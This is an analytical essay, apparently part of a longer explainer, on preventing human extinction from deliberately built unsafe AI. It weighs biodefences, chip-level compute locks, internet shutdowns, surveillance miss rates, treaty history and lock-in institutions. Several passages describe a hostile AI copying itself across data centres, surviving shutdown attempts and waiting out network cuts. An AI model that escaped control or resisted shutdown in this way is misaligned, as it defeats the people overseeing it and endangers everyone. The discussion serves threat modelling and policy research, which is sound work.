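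Whether this would work depends on how contagious the disease is. If each infected person would normally infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. That threshold is 67 per cent for *R* = 3 and 93 per cent for a disease as contagious as measles, with *R* at about 15. If clean air alone halved transmission, masks and isolation would have to prevent a third of the remaining infections for *R* = 3, but 87 per cent for the measles-like disease. The cultist in Nielsen's example asked for a virus as contagious as measles, so Buterin's 60 per cent might not be enough.

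Filtration would still give other defences more time to work. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak could grow from a thousand cases to a billion in about 60 days. If precautions lengthened the doubling time to twelve days, the same growth would take about 240 days. Buterin hopes that hospitals will be able to make a new vaccine from published instructions within weeks. AI might design the vaccine even faster, but people would have to manufacture, test and deliver it.

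Filters and masks also work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Reusable respirators could keep power stations, farms and hospitals running, which would prevent many of the indirect deaths that worry Nielsen. At an assumed price of $40 each, respirators for 500 million essential workers would cost $20 billion, less than a tenth of what the United States spent on fire protection in 2014. But respirators would do little against a disease that spread through food or water, and even less against mirror bacteria that attacked crops and wild plants.

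Shelters are a last resort if all other defences fail. A few thousand people with their own air, water and food could outlast many diseases, and might be enough to rebuild the population. If each of ten shelters had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, all ten would fail only about one time in a thousand. A hostile AI that was still active would make those failures far less independent, because it could look for the shelters or wait for the people to come out. Shelters therefore protect best against a builder who releases one devastating weapon and cannot attack again.

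### Shutting down an AI that has spread

An AI that has copied itself to many computers is hard to remove. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. About ten would survive on average, and the chance of finding them all would be 0.004 per cent. Any survivor could start copying itself again. The most capable models are too large to run on most phones and home computers, so defenders could concentrate on data centres and other large collections of chips.

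Buterin suggests preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so governments could not exempt a favoured company or their own army. Consumer computers would not need the signatures. Buterin proposes this mainly to slow AI development after a warning, and thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

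Using the lock against an AI that is already attacking could backfire. Suppose that defenders have 99 units of compute on chips with the lock, and that the attacker has one unit on chips without it. If the lock cut the defenders' compute by 90 per cent, they would have 9.9 units, still far more than the attacker. A 99 per cent cut would leave them with 0.99, slightly less than the attacker. The lock would therefore work best against an AI that depends on ordinary data centres. If the AI's builder had prepared his own hardware without the lock, using the lock could destroy the defenders' lead. Exempting trusted defenders would avoid this, but it would give somebody the power to decide whom to trust.

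Governments could also cut internet connections to stop copies of the AI from spreading or working together. Hospitals, banks and the defenders' own teams would lose their connections too, and any copy with its own electricity could wait until the network returned. Cutting the power would stop more copies but cause many more deaths. A government could also explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to wreck electronics over a huge area, but this might cause much of the harm the attacker intended.

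The less destructive measures depend on preparation. Someone must have the authority to turn off a data centre, know which customers' programs are running there, and be able to restart essential services from clean copies. Governments would also need to act within hours. In the Hugging Face case, the agents did much of their work in 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone.

### How much surveillance defence could replace

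Defence reduces the need for surveillance because the authorities can miss some attempts without everyone dying. Suppose they prevent a share *s* of attempts, and that defence stops a share *d* of the remainder from causing extinction. With *m* independent attempts, the probability of extinction is

1 − [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]^*m*.

If one person in a billion wanted to kill everyone and all eight of them tried, keeping the total risk at 1 per cent would require the following:

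| Attempts that defence can stop (*d*) | Attempts that the authorities must prevent (*s*) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.87% |
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | None |

Even with a defence that works nine times out of ten, the authorities would still need to stop almost everyone from building unsafe AI. Only an extremely good defence would let them relax those efforts much. The calculation also overstates how well defence would work, because a capable attacker would look for the method of attack it handles worst, and a weakness that let one attack through would probably let the next one through.

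Even an imperfect defence could change what the authorities have to watch, though. Tests of sewage and indoor air can detect a new virus without identifying who is carrying it, and network monitoring can reveal an intruder without recording what people say at home. Because these methods detect signs of an attack, they would give a later warning than a camera worn by the builder. They could replace the camera only if the defence can still work by then.

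AI companies could also monitor their own services more closely. Barak compares a model's refusals to a lock and monitoring to an alarm, and argues that an alarm protects a house better. An attacker needs to get past refusals only once, but has to avoid setting off the alarm with every request. Companies would have to know who their customers are and investigate suspicious ones, which is much less intrusive than watching everybody. But they could not monitor a model that someone has downloaded.

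The amount of surveillance still needed depends on the attack that is hardest to survive. Clean air would reduce the need to watch people who work with viruses, and better software would reduce the need to watch hackers. But if a superintelligence found a weapon that nobody could block or survive, people would have to prevent every attempt to use it, whatever other defences they had built.

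## Whether prevention could last indefinitely

Even if people stopped every attempt this year, they would have to do it again next year, and small yearly risks add up. Let *h* be the chance in a given year that someone gets through and kills everyone. The chance that prevention lasts *T* years is then

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_*T*).

If the yearly risk *h* never changes, the chance of prevention lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which approaches zero over time for any *h* above zero. A yearly risk of 1 per cent leaves a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and a risk of 0.1 per cent leaves the same chance of lasting a millennium. Over periods ten times as long, both chances fall below one in 20,000.

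Prevention could last indefinitely if the risk of failure keeps falling fast enough. If the yearly risk *h* starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years, the chance that prevention never fails is about 75 per cent, and almost all of the danger comes in the first century. *What is existential security?* quotes a similar example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never having an existential catastrophe. Ord suggests treating risk as a fixed budget that all future generations have to share.

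The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, failure would still be certain eventually, although humanity would have about an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million years. *What is existential security?* gives the example of a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. Prevention therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the total risk has to stay small for as long as prevention is needed.

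### How many attempts the authorities could miss

If capable people make *n* attempts a year and the authorities miss a share *m* of them, then

*h* = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*, which is close to *nm* when *nm* is small.

Bostrom's guess implies that about 8,000 people worldwide could not be deterred. If all of them were capable and 1 per cent tried each year, there would be 80 attempts a year. To hold *h* at 0.1 per cent, the authorities could miss only about one attempt in 80,000. The table shows how much this limit depends on the number of people willing to kill everyone.

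| Willing and capable people | Attempts a year | Misses allowed if *h* is 1% | Misses allowed if *h* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 800 | 8 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 80 |

The bottom row looks achievable for a competent police force, but the top row does not. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each of 80 attempts a year would have a 7.7 per cent risk of missing at least one in any given year, and would probably miss one within nine years.

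Nobody could confirm from experience that a system was good enough for the top row. If the authorities have stopped all of *N* attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, only that they miss fewer than about 3 in *N*. To show that they miss fewer than one in 80,000, they would need a perfect record over 240,000 attempts, which would take 3,000 years at 80 attempts a year. They could stage mock attempts much more often, but those would test only the methods the testers had thought of.

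The number of people able to build unsafe AI would probably grow as chips and training methods improved. If attempts rose by 10 per cent a year for a century, the authorities would have to go from missing one attempt in 80,000 to one in about 1.1 billion just to keep the risk constant. To reduce the risk, they would have to improve even faster. Any long period of prevention would need limits on hardware and research, because only those controls keep the number of attempts from growing.

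### Several barriers at once

No single barrier has to be that reliable. If an attacker has to get past several barriers and they fail independently, the chance of getting past them all is

*m* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ.

Three barriers that each miss one attempt in 50 would together miss only one in 125,000, which is good enough even for the top row. For example, chip inspectors might miss one builder in 50, informants might miss one in 50 of the builders the inspectors missed, and defenders might fail to contain one in 50 of the AIs that got out.

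But barriers often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a chance *c* that something defeats all three at once. The overall miss rate is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₁*m*₂*m*₃.

If *c* is only one in 1,000, the three barriers fail to stop about one attempt in 990, and adding more barriers with the same weakness would hardly help. With 80 attempts a year, the chance that at least one gets through in a given year would be almost 8 per cent.

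*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques and seven ways they might fail, to examine whether the techniques would fail together. If they all failed under the same conditions, using several would offer no more protection than using one. The same is true of barriers against someone building unsafe AI on purpose.

Many of those barriers share weaknesses. A training method that needed only a few chips would let a builder avoid chip registers and satellites, buy less equipment, and use fewer helpers who might inform on him. A war between the United States and China would end joint inspections just when both governments had the most reason to take risks with AI. An official who wanted everyone dead might know how several of the barriers worked. Barriers that rely on very different things are more likely to fail independently. Clean air in public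 buildings, for instance, protects people equally well whether or not inspectors have found the builder's chips.

### A model of civilizations with cheap weapons

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did a similar calculation for biological weapons. Sotos, a physician at the California National Guard's headquarters, wanted to estimate how long a civilization can keep sending signals to the stars. In his model, *E* people or governments each have the means to end civilization, and each has a chance *P* of using it in any year. The chance of surviving *y* years is

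(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*),

so *E* × *P* is roughly the yearly risk *h*. Half of all civilizations would end within about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

To estimate how large *E* might become, Sotos counted people who had published scientific papers on genetic techniques. Almost 180,000 had written five or more such papers in eight years. If a discovery gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a given year, half of all civilizations would end within about 700 years. The chance of disaster within the first ten years would be 1 per cent. If all 180,000 authors had the means, half of all civilizations would end within about 39 years.

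These figures assume that *E* stays constant. If it grew by only 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190.

Sotos counts only people whose weapons would get past the available defences, so better defences would make *E* smaller. He doubts defences would keep it at zero for long. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, people could be exposed for a million years. Governments would also have to decide in time to use a vaccine or other defence, and an attacker could try to interfere with that decision.

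The model is a limited guide to extinction. Its endpoint is the loss of interstellar communication, which could happen while millions of people were still alive. Someone who writes papers on genetics can't necessarily build a weapon, and the values of *P* are guesses. But the model does not depend on biology, and Sotos notes that machine intelligences could also count towards *E*.

Sotos also says that allowing *P* to vary would make the results worse. This is true if some people are more dangerous than others. In the extreme case, one capable person who is certain to act ends civilization at once. But if the uncertainty is about how dangerous the world is as a whole, humanity's long-term chances are better than they would be if the risk were known to equal the average. Suppose that *h* is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, but the chance of lasting a century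 is 57 per cent instead of 37, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is still about 50 per cent. So someone who thinks the world may not be vulnerable at all has reason to think humanity has a fair chance of surviving even for very long periods.

### How long restraint has lasted

Governments and investors have sometimes held back from technologies that were possible and useful, although people often assume that somebody will eventually build any such technology. Governments have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the one dropped on Hiroshima,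 but nobody built it. For centuries, investors in England stayed away from mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The true number of such cases is probably higher, since a weapon that nobody built leaves few records. But the restraint often had little to do with danger. Some projects cost too much, and others lost out in disputes between government departments. Many also offered no profit until they were complete, whereas AI companies can sell each new model on the way to superintelligence.

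Treaties against weapons of mass destruction have had mixed results:

- **Biological weapons.** The treaty took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. Anthrax from a secret Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.
- **Chemical weapons.** The treaty took effect in 1997 and does have inspectors. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.
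- **Nuclear weapons.** The treaty against their spread took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built their first nuclear weapons after that, although only North Korea had been a member when it started. South Africa later dismantled its bombs.

These treaties probably kept many weapons from being built, but a ban on an AI able to kill everyone would have to work far better. Four more states acquired nuclear weapons in 56 years, an average of one every 14 years. At that rate, if each new nuclear-armed state had caused extinction, humanity would have had about an even chance of surviving the first decade.

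That comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because many governments want nuclear weapons for security and very few people want everyone dead. But a nuclear programme needs uranium, large factories and hundreds of specialists, and cheap AI might one day need none of these.

Governments have also found it hard to remove a danger they all recognized. At the height of the Cold War there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Bostrom points out that getting rid of all or most of them would have greatly reduced the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind.

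A permanent ban would also need institutions that outlast their founders. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39 per cent) no longer existed by 2015. Organizations with members all over the world survived significantly more often than regional ones, which is encouraging for a global AI agency. But security organizations ceased to exist more often than average, usually during periods of international conflict, and tended not to have successors. An AI agency would be both global and concerned with security, so it is hard to say which pattern it would follow.

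States themselves seem to become more fragile as they age, at least for a time. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study of premodern societies led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Some of them lasted for millennia, but the risk remained after it levelled off. Modern states may behave differently, and a ban could outlive a government if the next one kept it. Still, neither study gives any reason to expect an institution's risk of failure to fall just because the institution is older.

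### Staying put or buying time

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the strictest limits on AI, do not think those limits could last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, or someone would eventually get around the ban. Keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Yudkowsky and Soares would consider this a poor choice even if it didn't, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

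Stopping technological progress may not be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, stopping all progress leaves its risk in place. Further progress might bring a technical solution, and it would make people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Their argument is strong against halting all technology, but weaker against a ban on one kind of AI, which would leave medicine, energy and most other research free to advance. Growth also makes computing cheaper, and society's greater willingness to pay for safety would not change the mind of someone who wants everyone dead.

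If permanent prevention is neither likely nor desirable, the purpose of prevention is to buy time for something better. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology will produce people intelligent enough to build a superintelligence safely on the first attempt. If these people were born in 2036 and began research at 25, the ban would have to last until at least 2061. With a 1 per cent risk of failure each year, prevention would have a 70 per cent chance of lasting 35 years. With a 0.1 per cent risk, the chance would be 97 per cent. Both chances are far higher than they would be over a thousand years.

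One objection is that some very intelligent people might want to destroy the world, and they would be more capable of it than people who want to today. Greater intelligence also might not make people wiser. Parents and governments would disagree about whether to engineer children at all, and a country that went ahead alone might alarm its rivals. The plan still ends with someone building a superintelligence, so it only works if that superintelligence can deal with everyone who would build another.

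### Handing the task to a safe superintelligence

A superintelligence that people could trust might handle much of the prevention itself. It could search for hidden data centres, design defences and watch for signs of an attack without showing anyone's private life to a human official. It would stay vigilant even after a million false alarms. Human institutions would then need to prevent extinction only until such an AI existed.

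Waiting longer would give researchers more time to make the AI safe, but would also give deliberate builders more time to succeed. The total chance of success is the chance that prevention lasts until the AI is built, multiplied by the chance that the AI is safe. Suppose that it would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe if developers built it now, and an 82 per cent chance if they waited a year. Waiting is worthwhile only if

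(1 − *h*) × 0.82 > 0.80,

which means that *h* has to be below about 2.4 per cent. Better prevention therefore justifies a longer wait, while a ban that is about to collapse may justify hurrying. A government could also exaggerate how close the ban was to collapse in order to justify building the AI first.

The main objection to using a superintelligence for prevention is that nobody knows how to confirm that one is safe, and a mistake could cause the extinction it was meant to prevent. Even a safe one would need enough power to stop governments as well as individuals, which would make its controllers, or the AI itself, a singleton (a single decision-maker with no rivals). People who oppose that much concentrated power might reasonably prefer a longer period of imperfect prevention.

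### Waiting for defence to win

Prevention could also end if defences improved enough that a hostile AI could no longer kill everyone. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause devastation, and closes when people can afford to stop the attack from doing unacceptable damage. He wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they guard against, or as soon afterwards as possible.

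This exit appeals to people who, like Buterin, do not want to depend on a single protector. It would also lower the risk gradually, because each new defence would make another kind of attack survivable.

But Bostrom warns that some vulnerabilities may be permanent, because attackers might have the advantage over defenders even after people have developed every possible technology. Such a vulnerability would end only if people forgot how to make the weapon. Nobody could be sure that defenders had a lasting advantage, either, since a superintelligence might later discover an attack that nobody had considered. A government that ended its controls too early might not be able to restore them in time.

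Settling other planets could be a different kind of defence. Sotos treats each inhabited planet as a separate civilization, because a single attack would be unlikely to end them all. This reasoning is more convincing for a disease than for a superintelligence, which could build its own spacecraft. Sotos also expects civilizations to develop dangerous biotechnology before they can settle other planets, so settlement may come too late.

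### Institutions that AI keeps stable

Human institutions drift because leaders die, successors reinterpret the rules and officials lose interest. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI as capable as people could remove these causes of change. An institution could store its goals digitally, use error correction to keep them intact, and have AI systems apply them to new situations. It could compare those systems with older copies and replace any whose goals had changed. If it also controlled most of the world's economic and military power, they thought it could last for millions or even trillions of years, an outcome they called lock-in.

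An institution might reach the very low risks that long survival requires by keeping several copies of its goals. Suppose it kept three, compared them once a year and restored any copy that differed from the other two. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted in a year, two or more would be corrupted in the same year only about three times in a million years. More copies would lower the risk further. But every copy would contain any mistake in the original goals, so here too a shared failure would limit the benefit of extra protection.

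The evidence for lock-in is theoretical, because no institution has ever worked this way. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that AI could make this the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". An institution that remained stable in every situation its designers had considered might still fail in an unforeseen one.

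Lasting prevention could also be disastrous, because the methods that would preserve a good ban on dangerous AI would preserve a tyranny equally well. Bostrom calls a world order of this kind a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try something better. Locking in the institution would make later capture less likely, but would give whoever designed it enormous influence over everyone born afterwards.

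The designers could try to make only the ban permanent and leave people free to change everything else. This would risk much less than fixing a whole society's values. But the institution would have to decide what counted as a dangerous AI as technology changed, and it would need enough power to overrule any government that disagreed. It would also depend on highly capable AI, which a ban such as MIRI's would stop anyone from developing. Governments would therefore have to make an exception to the ban to make it permanent, and the exception would be safe only if they had already solved much of the alignment problem.
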